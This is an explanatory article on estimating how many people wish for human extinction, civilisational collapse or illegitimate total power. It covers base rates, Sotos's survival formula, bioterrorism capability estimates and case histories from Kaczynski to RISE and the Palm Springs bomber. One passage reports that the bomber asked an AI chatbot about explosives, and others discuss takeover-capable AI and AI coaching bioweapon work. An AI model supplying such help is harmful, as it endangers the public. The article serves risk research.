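# How many people seek mass destruction or illegitimate total power

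## What is counted: wishes, plans and attempts

Some people have wanted to kill most of humanity, bring down civilisation, or rule a country or the whole world with nobody able to check them. Researchers who study existential risk, meaning events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, ask how many such people there are and how many would act if they had the means. Most of the relevant data comes from research on terrorism, coups, mass killing and personality, where scholars collected it for other purposes. Interest in the question has grown with artificial intelligence. If developers build a takeover-capable AI, meaning a system able to overpower the rest of humanity if someone directs it or leaves it to do so, the number of people who would give that order will matter a great deal.

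Direct evidence is thin because very few people have ever had the means of mass destruction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), counts nine states with nuclear weapons and no non-state group believed to have had one. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record is as consistent with thousands of people being willing to destroy a city but never getting near a bomb as it is with almost nobody being willing. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) identified several violent groups that had shown an interest in ending humanity or civilisation, and judged that their ambition had vastly exceeded their capability. Lack of means may therefore explain the absence of a catastrophe at least as much as lack of will does.

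### The aims

Émile Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four goals that "destroying the world" can mean, and Kallenborn and Ackerman give an example of each.

- **Killing a large part of humanity.** RISE, a radical environmental group, meant to kill off the existing population and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries.
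- **Destroying civilisation.** Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial society and would have been content to leave people alive in something like the Stone Age.
- **Provoking a final war.** This was the purpose of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect whose members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.
- **Causing extinction.** The manifesto of the Gaia Liberation Front describes humankind as a cancer to be cut out of the planet.

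Only the aim of extinction is omnicidal in the strict sense of seeking the death of all human beings. It is also by far the most demanding aim. Torres (2016) illustrates this in *Agential Risks* by imagining a world where every citizen can reach a "doomsday button" and asking who would press it. To press it knowingly, a person must accept their own death and also want everyone else's. Most states and most political terrorists meet neither condition, because they want to change or rule humanity and so need it to exist. Torres found no notable apocalyptic sect that had met both, although some had preached mass killing and others had carried out mass suicide.

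People with the same aim can also have different motives. Some might want extinction for the sake of other species, and others to end all suffering. Philosophers call the second view strong negative utilitarianism, and as of 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman had not yet seen any non-state actor explicitly adopt it as a platform.

Illegitimate total power is a fifth aim, outside Torres's four. It means unchecked control over a state or the world, taken outside lawful process. A general who seizes the capital may be seeking it, and so may an elected president who carries out a self-coup, a sudden and illegal move by a sitting leader to keep or extend power. People who seek such power need living subjects, unlike people who want everyone dead. Torres classes a permanent global tyranny as a catastrophe that humanity would survive in lasting deprivation.

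The motives differ too. Bostrom observes that only someone with quite unusual values would blow up a city at great personal sacrifice, whereas nearly everyone is motivated by money, power and status. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar division in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He treats destruction as mainly a danger from individuals and small groups, and the seizure of power as mainly a danger from larger and more established actors. A single rate for "bad actors" would therefore mix two groups that have different members and probably differ in size.

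When the means is an AI system, the unit to count is the malicious principal, meaning a person or group who directs one towards mass destruction or illegitimate total power. A sect of ten thousand under one leader counts as one principal. The definition leaves out accidents, which Torres calls "error" as opposed to "terror" and expects to involve far more people. It also leaves out AI systems that pursue such an end without human direction.

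### From belief to attempt

A person who thinks humanity deserves to end may go on to wish for that end, plan it, prepare for it and attempt it. Fewer people reach each stage because each demands more than the one before. Believing or wishing can take little or no effort. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that many believers in a coming apocalypse are content to get ready while outside forces do the destroying, and that only those who think they must bring it about themselves are dangerous. The Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola expressed a wish without a plan when he declared that he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing a button meant that millions of people would die. A plan requires a method that the planner thinks could work. Preparation takes money, time and often accomplices, any of whom may go to the police. Whoever makes the attempt usually risks prison or death.

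The best-known research on this gap concerns ordinary political violence. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko argue that extreme opinion and extreme action form two separate pyramids, each with its own levels, rather than a single ladder. According to a summary by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, they base their model on the observation that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them, and that many people who do act had no radical ideas beforehand.

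McCauley wrote in an article for ProSocial World (2023) that about 100,000 Muslims in the United States believe suicide attacks on civilians are often or sometimes justified in defence of Islam, and that fewer than a thousand count as security threats. Both numbers are rough. A person can think an attack justified without wishing to carry one out, and a "security threat" is someone who might act, so the number who attack is smaller still. The ratio also comes from a cause with organisations to join and enemies to fight, and nobody has measured the equivalent ratio for people who want humanity gone.

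McCauley also found that many recruits join for status, comradeship, revenge or escape from their own troubles, which suggests that a leader bent on mass destruction could gather followers who do not share the aim. Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt this when the aim is worldwide destruction. They assume that family ties, romance or thrill-seeking would seldom lead anyone to accept it, so most members of such a group would have to share an ideology, and few ideologies would support that aim. If they are right, the need for accomplices has been a major obstacle to these plans, and an AI system that did the accomplices' work would remove it.

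Different kinds of evidence cover different steps between a wish and an attempt. Polls and psychological surveys of the public measure beliefs and wishes. Manifestos record wishes and occasionally a plan. Police and court files describe preparation, but only where somebody noticed it. Terrorism databases mostly count attempts. AI companies that review misuse of their products find requests, which may express anything from idle curiosity to preparation. A survey figure can therefore be ten thousand times larger than a figure from an attack database without either being wrong.

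### Rates, stocks and flows

A base rate is how often something occurs in a defined population over a defined time, before anything is known about the particular case. Its numerator is the number of people or events that count, and its denominator is the population they come from. The choice of denominator can change the rate enormously. McCauley's thousand security threats are one in a hundred of the Americans who hold the opinion in question, and about three in a million of all Americans. Which figure to use depends on who, and how many people, will be able to direct the capability without anyone else's consent. A rate for the general public is of little use for estimating the risk from a dozen executives or generals.

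The count also depends on the time period. It can be a stock, the number of people who hold an intention now, or a flow, the number who form it or act on it each year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows why it is useful to separate the two. Its risk model estimates the number of attackers separately from the attempts each makes per year, and the experts consulted gave different reasons for each estimate. When estimating the number of ransomware criminals, some thought the hardest barrier was getting accepted by a criminal network (the LockBit gang asked for a deposit of one bitcoin), which AI does not lower. When estimating attempts per criminal, they expected AI to save a great deal of technical labour, but some asked whether gangs would want to attack more often and draw attention to themselves.

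If a powerful means of mass destruction became available to everyone at once, the first year's attempts would come from all the people already willing to use it. Attempts in later years would come mostly from people who had become willing since then. Annual attack counts from the past, when the means were poor, don't measure the size of either group well.

### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom's 2019 paper calls the few actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Its thesis is that technology may at some point make the devastation of civilisation very likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, no one can reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives are diverse enough to include those of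 the apocalyptic residual.

To show why a small residual could be enough to end civilisation, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that hundreds of cities would then be lost, because any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy one. He lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and plain curiosity as motives. This list is broader than the definition, because an extortionist or a curious teenager need not want civilisation to end. In his scenario, it ends only because so many people each destroy one city. The residual is therefore a larger group than the omnicidal, and the two have to be counted separately.

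Bostrom calls it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be more than eight thousand people today, but he offers no data for the figure. His argument relies on the law of large numbers, which makes it possible to turn a known rate into a reliable count for a large population, but not to find the rate itself. Kallenborn and Ackerman start from the same reasoning about human variety and conclude only that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people will decide to exterminate humanity, which is nearer to one in a billion. The two claims are compatible, since both are minimums and the second concerns a more extreme aim, but the gap between them shows how little we can learn about the number of such people from human variety alone.

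Bostrom gives a reason why rough numbers may be good enough. Nobody knows how many willing people a new technology would require before civilisation fell. It might take one person or many thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude (each factor of ten) as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing people (the residual) then prevents disaster only if the required number lies between the old total and the new one. That interval covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders, the chance of this is 5 to 10 percent, which matches the reduction in risk that Bostrom suggests. By the same reasoning, an error of a factor of two in the estimate does little harm, but an error of a factor of a thousand could be decisive.

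People also belong to the residual to different degrees. One measure is how much they would sacrifice or endure, from making an anonymous donation to a catastrophic project to suffering torture and the death of the people they love. Another is how likely success must be before they act. Some would act only if their own act were sure to be decisive, while others would work for years to raise the chance of catastrophe by a percentage point. Linkola, taken at his word, would have given his life, but he asked for a button that was certain to work. People like him are harmless until mass killing becomes easy and reliable.

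### Why intent and capacity need separate estimates

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, compares two worlds. In one, almost every citizen has access to weapons that could destroy everything, but the citizens are pacifists. In the other, only a quarter of the citizens have access to a single such weapon, but they are all psychopaths. The second world is more dangerous despite having fewer weapons, so counting only weapons would misjudge the risk, as would counting only psychopaths if they had no weapons to use.

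Luca Righetti of the research institute GovAI, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), estimates separately how many people could engineer a virus to start an epidemic alone and how many of those would try in a given year. One group he considers is the roughly 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. Perhaps 1 percent of them, or 200,000 people, could do it, and 0.03 per million of those would try each year. That gives 0.006 attempts a year, or one in about 170 years. Righetti then supposes that AI systems can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack. The capable share rises to 11 percent, or 2.2 million people, and the rate of trying doubles to 0.06 per million, which gives one attempt every seven or eight years.

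Most of that increase comes from greater capacity, but Righetti also assumes that the rate of trying doubles because the task has become easier. That assumption is unmeasured but reasonable, because people seldom plan what they think is impossible, so some of those who would attack if they could are not planning anything now.

Amodei suggests that skill and the wish to kill may be negatively correlated, because someone able to release a plague has probably spent years in disciplined study and has a career to lose. AI would break that link by giving the skill to people who lack the discipline. Righetti's figures seem to point the other way, since they put the rate of trying among people with doctorates in laboratory biology at ten times that of science graduates in general. Both could be right if murderous wishes are rarer among biologists but a biologist who has one is much more likely to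 think of using a virus.

Making mass destruction easier would not necessarily lead everyone who wishes for it to attempt it. Amodei thinks the best objection to his own worry is that bad actors may not want to use what AI offers. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim, does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and would take months of patience that most disturbed individuals lack. He still considers this weak protection, because ideological terrorists have shown such patience and even a rare motive needs to occur only once. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which separates the rate of attempts from the rate of success, rates an AI-driven rise in attempts as a "realistic possibility" in the near term, because motivation and organisation still limit who tries. It rates a rise as likely once AI agents can do more of the work themselves.

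Intent can also grow after the means become available. Torres suggests that some kinds of people, such as negative utilitarians, might pose a danger only after world-destroying technologies become widely available. Bostrom expects the first attack of a new kind to give many more people the idea, so a rate measured before that attack would be too low for the years after it.

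## What a small rate of intent implies when many people hold the means

A one-in-ten-million chance that a particular person will end civilisation this year is negligible, but the risk is no longer negligible when ten thousand people each pose it every year for centuries. The physician John Sotos (2019) expressed this relation as a formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. The paper belongs to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where researchers want to know how long a civilisation lasts once it can send signals into space. Sotos argues that biotechnology may keep that time short by giving thousands or millions of individuals a power that only a few people held before.

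### The formula

Sotos's model needs two numbers. E is the number of people able to end civilisation, and P is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. Each person refrains for a year with probability 1 − P. If they all decide independently, the probability that everyone refrains is (1 − P) multiplied by itself E times. Over y years there are y times as many factors, so the probability that civilisation survives is

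(1 − P)^(E × y)

The median survival time is the number of years this probability takes to fall to one half. It equals ln(0.5) / (E × ln(1 − P)), where ln is the natural logarithm. When P is small, ln(1 − P) is close to −P, so the median is about 0.7 / (E × P). The mean is longer, just under 1 / (E × P), because a few civilisations would, by luck, survive for a very long time.

In one of Sotos's cases, 10,000 people have the means and each has a yearly probability of one in 10 million. In another, a million people have the means and each has a yearly probability of one in a billion. E × P is one in a thousand in both cases, so the median is about 693 years. The risk reaches 1 percent after about ten years and 9.5 percent after a century. Each person in the larger group is a hundred times less dangerous, but civilisation is no safer because the group is a hundred times larger.

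Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, based E, a rough count of the people who could make or copy a plague able to end civilisation, on PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. About 180,000 people wrote five or more articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Righetti started from degrees, personal wealth, laboratory skill and the ability to avoid detection, and estimated that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus, with a range of 23,000 to 405,000. The two estimates of how many people have roughly the right skills differ by only about a factor of two, but neither shows that anybody can make a virus that would end civilisation.

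Sotos assumed values for P rather than measuring it. For 180,000 people, a P of one in a million gives a median of 3.8 years, and a P of one in a billion gives 3,800 years. The 2019 paper's forecast that human civilisation has a median of decades to centuries left corresponds to a P between about one in 10 million and one in 100 million for a group of that size. Civilisation's survival so far rules out few values of P. Even at one in a million, civilisation would have had about a one-in-seven chance of lasting the eleven years since 2015, and if it had ended, nobody would be here to record that.

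An earlier paper, Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), makes a similar argument. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilisations. Cooper's solution is that each civilisation destroys itself when an individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

The formula gives very different answers depending on whether P is the probability of ending civilisation or only of trying to. In a world of 10 billion people, each with a yearly probability of one in 10 million of ending civilisation, the median survival time is about six hours. If one in 10 million were instead the yearly probability of an attempt, and only one attempt in a million succeeded, the median would be 693 years.

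### Attempts that fail

Police and historians can count attempts, but using the rate of attempts as P assumes that every attempt succeeds despite any defences. If attempts fail independently of one another, we can correct for this by multiplying that rate by the chance of success. When one attempt in five succeeds, the median survival time is five times as long as it would be if every attempt succeeded.

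Righetti's model of bioterrorism assumes that about two thirds of the biologists with doctorates who could make a virus in a laboratory would also overcome the practical obstacles, such as the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and that about a quarter of other capable people would. In the model, a released virus has about a 20 percent chance of starting an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Combined with the rates of trying, these figures give a 0.15 percent chance of such an epidemic each year, or a median wait of about 460 years. The median death toll is 2.5 million, about one person in 3,000 worldwide. The wait for an attack that ended civilisation would be longer, but Righetti does not estimate by how much.

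Sotos expects defence to lag behind attack in biotechnology. Microbes can spread widely before anyone has a countermeasure, repairing a body is harder than harming it, and defenders must prepare for every weapon while an attacker needs only one. These are good reasons to think that some attacks would succeed, but not to assume that every attack would.

The chance of failure also affects which people pose the most risk. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models an attack as a chain of steps, with a few powerful actors and a great many weak ones. When the chain is long, the most likely culprit is a powerful actor. As it gets shorter, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits. For example, if ten state laboratories each had a 90 percent chance of completing any one step, 10,000 amateurs each had a 30 percent chance, and all of them tried a ten-step attack, three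 or four laboratories would succeed and probably no amateurs. With two steps, eight laboratories and about 900 amateurs would succeed. A technology that removes steps can therefore raise the effective E enormously even if nobody's intentions change.

Attempts may also fail for a shared reason. If no virus can end civilisation, every attempt to end it with one will fail, however many people try. Using an average chance of success for each attempt hides this possibility and overstates the risk over long periods.

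### Imitation and changing rates

Sotos's model assumes that people don't influence one another, but Righetti points out that terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen a year in the 2010s, and half of them were carried out by people inspired by a movement but unconnected to any group.

Imitation matters only if attempts can fail, because a successful first attempt leaves nobody to copy it. If each failed attempt inspires half of another one on average, the overall rate of attempts doubles. If the same number of attempts were instead clustered in time, civilisation would be expected to survive longer, because ten attempts in one year can end it only once. It is also hard to predict what will inspire imitators. Righetti notes that COVID-19, a vivid demonstration of what a virus can do, does not seem to have made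 biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of ISIS or al-Qaeda.

The assumption that E and P stay constant probably matters more, since the worry is that the means are spreading. If E × P starts at one in a thousand and doubles every ten years, the median falls from 693 years to 56. If it halves every ten years, the risk over all future time totals only 1.4 percent. A forecast over centuries therefore depends at least as much on the trend as on the starting rate.

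### Unequal rates and unknown rates

People differ in how dangerous they are, and nobody knows exactly how dangerous they are on average. For a given average, differences between people shorten a civilisation's expected survival, while uncertainty about a single rate that everyone shares lengthens it.

Take two people who decide independently and whose chances of acting average 50 percent. The probability that both refrain is 25 percent if each has a 50 percent chance of acting, but zero if one is certain to act and the other certain not to. In general, for a given average, the probability that everyone refrains is highest when everyone is equally likely to act. This follows from a theorem of Wassily Hoeffding that Tang and Tang (2019) review in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, a survey of independent events with unequal probabilities.

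They also give a bound on the size of the effect, which depends on the sum of the squared probabilities and so is tiny when every probability is small. For example, if ten of Sotos's 10,000 people each carry a risk of one in 10,000 a year and the rest carry none, the median of 693 years shortens by less than two weeks.

When people pose unequal risks, Sotos's 2021 paper adds up their yearly probabilities of ending civilisation, which works well as long as no one's probability exceeds about 10 percent. A person three times as dangerous as the others counts as three people. By the same rule, a hostile superintelligence with a 5 percent yearly chance of ending civilisation would add as much risk as 50,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each.

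A more dramatic case in the same paper covers the 2,755 people and families who had at least a billion dollars in 2021, assuming a plague would cost that much. If each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a plague, the median wait is 251 years. If just one of them instead has a 15 percent chance per year, the median falls to 4.2 years. Almost all of the drop comes from the higher total risk, which one very dangerous person can dominate, rather than from the risk being uneven. Spreading the same total evenly over all 2,755 would give a median of 4.5 years.

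Now suppose that everyone has the same P but nobody knows its value. E × P is equally likely to be one in 10,000 a year or 19 in 10,000, so the average is still one in a thousand. The chance of surviving a thousand years is then 53 percent, compared with 37 percent if the rate were known to be one in a thousand. The median survival time rises from 693 years to about 1,160. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the survival curve bends upwards and its average height across the two rates is therefore greater than its height at the average rate. Civilisation has a good chance of lasting a thousand years if the rate is low, which raises the average chance of survival by more than the high rate reduces it.

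The same mathematics appears in biologists' and psychologists' studies of delayed rewards. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes Sozou's result that when the yearly risk of losing a reward is constant but uncertain, the chance of still having it after t years can fall as 1 / (1 + kt), much more slowly than an exponential decline. This happens when the possible values of the risk follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which makes low risks likelier than high ones.

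The result badly weakens Sotos's solution to the Fermi paradox. Sotos calculates that only one civilisation in 10^24 would remain after 80 times the median survival time, or about 55,000 years, because the number halves 80 times. This calculation assumes that every civilisation has the same E × P. If E × P varied between civilisations as in Sozou's formula, with a mean of one in a thousand, about one in 56 would still exist after that time.

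Uncertainty about the rate is not similarly reassuring about the near future, because the risk over the first ten years is about 1 percent whether E × P is known to be one in a thousand or could be either of the two values above. Over short periods, the risk depends on the average of the possible rates, which is determined mostly by the highest ones. Suppose that 10,000 people have the means, and that P is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10 million, one in 100 million, one in a billion or one in 10 billion. The ten-year risk is 0.1 percent using the middle value, but 2.1 percent when averaged over all five. When the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, a single best guess can easily understate the risk twentyfold.

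### A lasting trait or a yearly chance

"One person in a million would do it" can describe a stock, in which one person in a million is always willing and everyone else never is. It can also describe a flow, as the model assumes, in which everyone has a one-in-a-million chance each year of becoming willing, perhaps through psychosis, bereavement or a new ideology.

The table shows the chance of at least one attempt under each reading. If willingness is a lasting trait, willing people act in the first year they have the means, and new people replace one fortieth of the holders each year, as in a profession with forty-year careers.

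| People with the means | First year, on either reading | Over 40 years, yearly chance | Over 40 years, lasting trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 33% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | 86% |

The stock and flow readings give the same result in the first year. Over forty years, the flow reading gives about twenty times as many expected attempts, so using an opinion survey's result as a yearly P could exaggerate the danger twentyfold. The difference matters most for groups of moderate size. With a million holders, an attempt is likely on either reading.

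What a quiet period shows also depends on whether willingness is a lasting trait or a yearly chance. If it is a lasting trait and willing people act at once, a year without an attempt shows that nobody who held the means that year is willing, so only newcomers remain a concern. If each person has some chance of becoming willing each year, the same people are as dangerous the next year as they were before. The truth is probably somewhere in between, with some people staying willing for decades and others for a few months.

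The number of people who hold the intention at any moment equals the number who form it each year multiplied by its average duration in years. Righetti cites a study in which lone terrorists went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 days for members of groups. If ten people a year began preparing and each continued for 1,900 days, about 52 would be preparing at any time. If they gave up after four months on average, there would be about three. The shorter duration may be more realistic for a task as hard as building a virus. Righetti surveyed biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records, who expected only about 35 percent of would-be attackers to persist for three months and 5 percent for a year.

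### Which rates would have to be known

For civilisation to be reasonably safe, with a risk below 1 percent a century, E × P must stay below about one in 10,000 a year. That means P must be below about one in 100,000 with ten holders, one in 100 million with 10,000 holders, and one in 10 billion with a million holders.

Watching the holders could not establish in time that the yearly probability is low enough. To be 95 percent confident that a yearly probability is below some limit, observers need about three divided by that limit in person-years without an event. For 10,000 holders and a limit of one in 100 million, that means 300 million person-years, which would take 30,000 years. A larger group supplies more person-years but needs a proportionally lower limit, so the wait is 30,000 years for any number of holders. The evidence has to come from much larger populations, in which almost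 no one has had the means.

How precisely we need to know the rate of intent depends on how many attempts to expect. Righetti's estimates of how many people would try to build an epidemic virus each year range from about 0.01 to 0.3 per million, depending on their training. If a billion people had the means, even the lowest rate would produce about a hundred attempts in ten years, and a better estimate would not change the conclusion that some would occur. If a million people had the means, the chance of at least one attempt in ten years would be 10 percent at the lowest rate and 95 percent at the highest, so narrowing the thirtyfold range would be most useful in this case. If only a dozen people had the means, the highest rate would produce fewer than four attempts per million years. Including one person with a one in a thousand chance of trying each year would raise that rate almost three-hundredfold,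 so the risk from such a small group depends mainly on whether it contains someone like that.

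## People and groups on record as wanting humanity or civilisation destroyed

*Who Would Destroy the World? Omnicidal Agents and Related Phenomena* (Torres, 2018) aims to be a comprehensive survey of people who have expressed a wish for humanity to die or civilisation to be destroyed, for instance in a diary or manifesto. Torres sorts them by motive, which may be religious, ethical, ecological or entirely personal. The survey is qualitative, so it doesn't estimate how many omnicidal people there are or what fraction of them turn to violence.

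The best-known individuals went very different distances beyond words.

| Person | Wish on record | What the person did | Others killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentti Linkola, Finland | Deaths of millions, to relieve nature | Wrote books and essays | 0 |
| Ted Kaczynski, US, 1978–1995 | End of industrial society | Sent or planted 16 bombs | 3 |
| Eric Harris, US, 1999 | Death of all or nearly all people | Attacked a school with Dylan Klebold | 13 |
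| Pekka-Eric Auvinen, Finland, 2007 | Named the human race among his targets | Shot people at his school | 8 |
| James Lee, US, 2010 | End of human births | Took hostages at a television company | 0 |
| Guy Bartkus, US, 2025 | End of life | Bombed a fertility clinic | 0 |

These six killed 24 people between them. Five of them used violence, but that share is not a good estimate for everyone with such wishes, because violence is usually the reason anyone reads their writings. Nobody outside Harris's family would have seen his journal if he hadn't attacked Columbine High School. Linkola, the one who wasn't violent, was an established author. Many obscure people may have written similar things that nobody recorded.

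It is also hard to tell how seriously to take such statements. In one journal entry Harris wrote that no human should survive, and in another he made an exception for about five people. Torres thinks Harris and Klebold would plausibly have pressed a doomsday button, since they were homicidal and suicidal and wanted their attack to be spectacular. If their largest bombs had worked, they could have killed all 488 students in the school cafeteria. But Torres also names revenge on school bullies as their probable deeper motive, and someone who wants to impress or punish an audience needs some of that audience to survive. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider a similar problem, that killing everyone to send a message would leave nobody to receive it. They answer that the killer might be addressing God, nature or some future species, though this explanation fits a religious or ecological attacker better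 than an angry teenager.

Torres uses Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who lost a long zoning dispute with his town, as the model of a person who might attack civilisation without meaning to kill anyone. In 2004 Heemeyer armoured a bulldozer and spent more than two hours knocking down buildings, then shot himself. Nobody else died. Torres asks what would happen if someone like him bore a grudge against civilisation as a whole, and thinks that people with private grievances may be the largest category of potential world-destroyers. Heemeyer's case shows that one aggrieved man can prepare patiently and in secret, but it is weak evidence about whether such people want to destroy civilisation, because his grudge was only against his town.

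### Destruction to make way for something better

Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three ideologies that could plausibly lead a group to seek the end of humanity or civilisation. One, which they call cathartic utopianism, is the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can follow. Their examples are Aum Shinrikyo; the American militia The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord; and Heaven's Gate, a sect that expected salvation from extraterrestrial beings.

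The militia's leader, James Ellison, taught that Christ would return after an apocalyptic race war. His followers wanted a catastrophe that white believers would survive, and they stockpiled poison to put into city water supplies. Federal agents surrounded their compound in Arkansas in 1985, and the members surrendered without a fight.

Heaven's Gate is a poor fit for a list of threats to humanity. In March 1997 its leader and 38 followers killed themselves in a house near San Diego, believing they would leave a doomed Earth for a higher existence. They harmed nobody outside the sect, so by Torres's test they were suicidal but not omnicidal. The same is true of most sects remembered for mass death, which were dangerous mainly to their own members. Over 900 people died in the Peoples Temple settlement at Jonestown, Guyana, in 1978, about a third of them children whom adults had poisoned. Nearly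 all the victims were members; the others were a visiting congressman and a few of his party. The leader, Jim Jones, had no plan for the rest of the world.

Extreme environmentalism, the second ideology, holds that humanity or its civilisation must be destroyed so that the rest of nature can flourish. Besides Linkola, Kaczynski and the Gaia Liberation Front, Kallenborn and Ackerman cite a 1989 article in the *Earth First! Journal* that called for research on a virus that would eliminate humans and no other species. It is unclear how many writers or readers were serious about this. Nobody has linked the Gaia Liberation Front to anything beyond its manifesto, and environmental activists as a whole have almost never killed anyone, even in campaigns that did great damage to property.

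RISE is the main exception, a group that went from ecological belief to preparation. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, a short version of Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument, places it in Chicago in the 1970s. Two college students, Allen Schwandner, 19, and Steven Pera, 18, founded the group and planned to spread disease across the world while protecting their own members. After running into practical difficulties, they reduced the plan to Chicago and other Midwestern cities. They recruited about half a dozen others, two of whom informed the authorities. Police arrested Schwandner and Pera in January 1972, before they had harmed anyone. Both jumped bail and fled to Cuba, where Schwandner died. Pera returned in 1975 and was sentenced to probation.

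RISE went beyond wishing and made plans and preparations, which hardly any group with such an aim has done. Two teenagers led it, and it had no money and very little chance of killing most of humanity. Its members meant to survive, so it was not strictly omnicidal.

In 2016 Torres expected both environmental and apocalyptic terrorism to grow considerably over the coming decades. Ten years later, no other group like RISE has come to light, and the violence that American police report as growing has a much less definite ideology.

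### Destruction to end suffering

The third ideology is strong negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering is the overriding moral aim. In 1958 the Scottish philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that, under this theory, a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly would seem to have a duty to use it, because that would prevent all future human suffering. Smart meant this as an objection to the theory, and most philosophers have taken it as one. As of 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent actor who had explicitly adopted the theory.

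Two years later an attack came close to being the missing case. On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring four people. The explosion wrecked much of the building, but the stored embryos survived. Federal investigators found that he had asked an AI chatbot about explosives. Mind Matters' *IVF Clinic Bomber Infected by Anti-Humanism* (2025), an opinion article, cites media reports that he was a "pro-mortalist" or an "anti-natalist". Pro-mortalists hold that death is better than life, while anti-natalists hold that no more people should be born, which need not involve harming anyone alive. Bartkus's website also promoted efilism, an online movement whose followers think all sentient life should end because it suffers. Lawfare, an American publication on national security, describes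 his attack as part of a supposed moral quest to end human life.

Efilism and strong negative utilitarianism are very close, since both argue from suffering to the conclusion that nobody should exist. After the Palm Springs attack, it is no longer safe to say that the third ideology has no violent adherents, though no known organisation has adopted it. Bartkus also had more personal motives. He said he was angry that he had been brought into existence without his consent, and he wrote about a close friend who had died a few weeks earlier.

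His choice of target fits the theory badly, because bombing one clinic could not noticeably reduce the world's population and it caused suffering. Torres argues that a negative utilitarian should prefer a weapon with a high probability of killing everyone to one that leaves survivors in misery. No individual has ever had such a weapon, so the scarcity of recorded attacks by negative utilitarians is weak evidence that none of them would use one.

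Mind Matters compares Bartkus with James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters in 2010. Lee demanded that the network stop encouraging births and broadcast programmes promoting sterilisation and infertility. Police shot him dead, and his hostages escaped unhurt. Both men objected to human reproduction, but Lee's reason was the damage people do to the planet, which puts him with the extreme environmentalists. He also demanded television programmes, so he presumably hoped to persuade people. Many people who want humanity to die out want it to happen by consent. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, asks its supporters only to stop having children.

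### Why groups should be rarer than individuals

An individual can come to want everyone dead for any reason, including severe depression, trauma, delusion or a private belief. A group needs several people who share that wish, so Kallenborn and Ackerman expect its members to need one of the few ideologies that support worldwide destruction. This is somewhat reassuring, because they also think a group of at least several people could cause existential harm much more easily than one person could.

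Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose one person in a million has the wish, such people are scattered at random, and everyone knows 500 others. Someone with the wish then has about a one-in-2,000 chance of knowing anyone who shares it. Among the 8,000 or so such people in the world, only about two pairs would know each other. A cell of five would practically never form by chance. It could form only if something brought willing people together or made others willing, and ideologies do both.

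The founders of RISE agreed with each other but had to recruit people who had not come to the idea on their own, and two of those recruits informed on them. If each recruit independently had a one-in-four chance of informing, a plot with six recruits would have only about an 18 percent chance of staying secret.

A shared experience can take the place of an ideology, however, at least when the intended victims are one nation and not everybody. In 1945 about fifty Jewish survivors of the Holocaust, led by the poet and former partisan Abba Kovner, formed the Avengers, or Nakam. They planned to poison the water supply of several German cities and kill six million Germans, one for each murdered Jew. The dead would have included children and people who had opposed the Nazis. Kovner obtained poison in Palestine, but British police arrested him on the voyage back to Europe in December 1945, and a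 companion threw the poison overboard. The others turned to a smaller plan, and in April 1946 they poisoned about 3,000 loaves of bread meant for captured SS men in a prison camp near Nuremberg. More than 2,000 prisoners fell ill, but no deaths have been confirmed.

The Avengers did not want to end humanity or civilisation, so they don't count as omnicidal. They matter here because, unlike the isolated, disturbed attacker, they were disciplined, trusted one another and had fought together. No member is known to have betrayed the larger plan while it was under way. The murder of their families and communities drove them to it, and most later settled in Israel and led ordinary lives. Ten years earlier or ten years later, probably almost none of them would have been willing to commit mass killing, so a great atrocity can create willing mass killers, for a time, among people with no earlier inclination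 to it.

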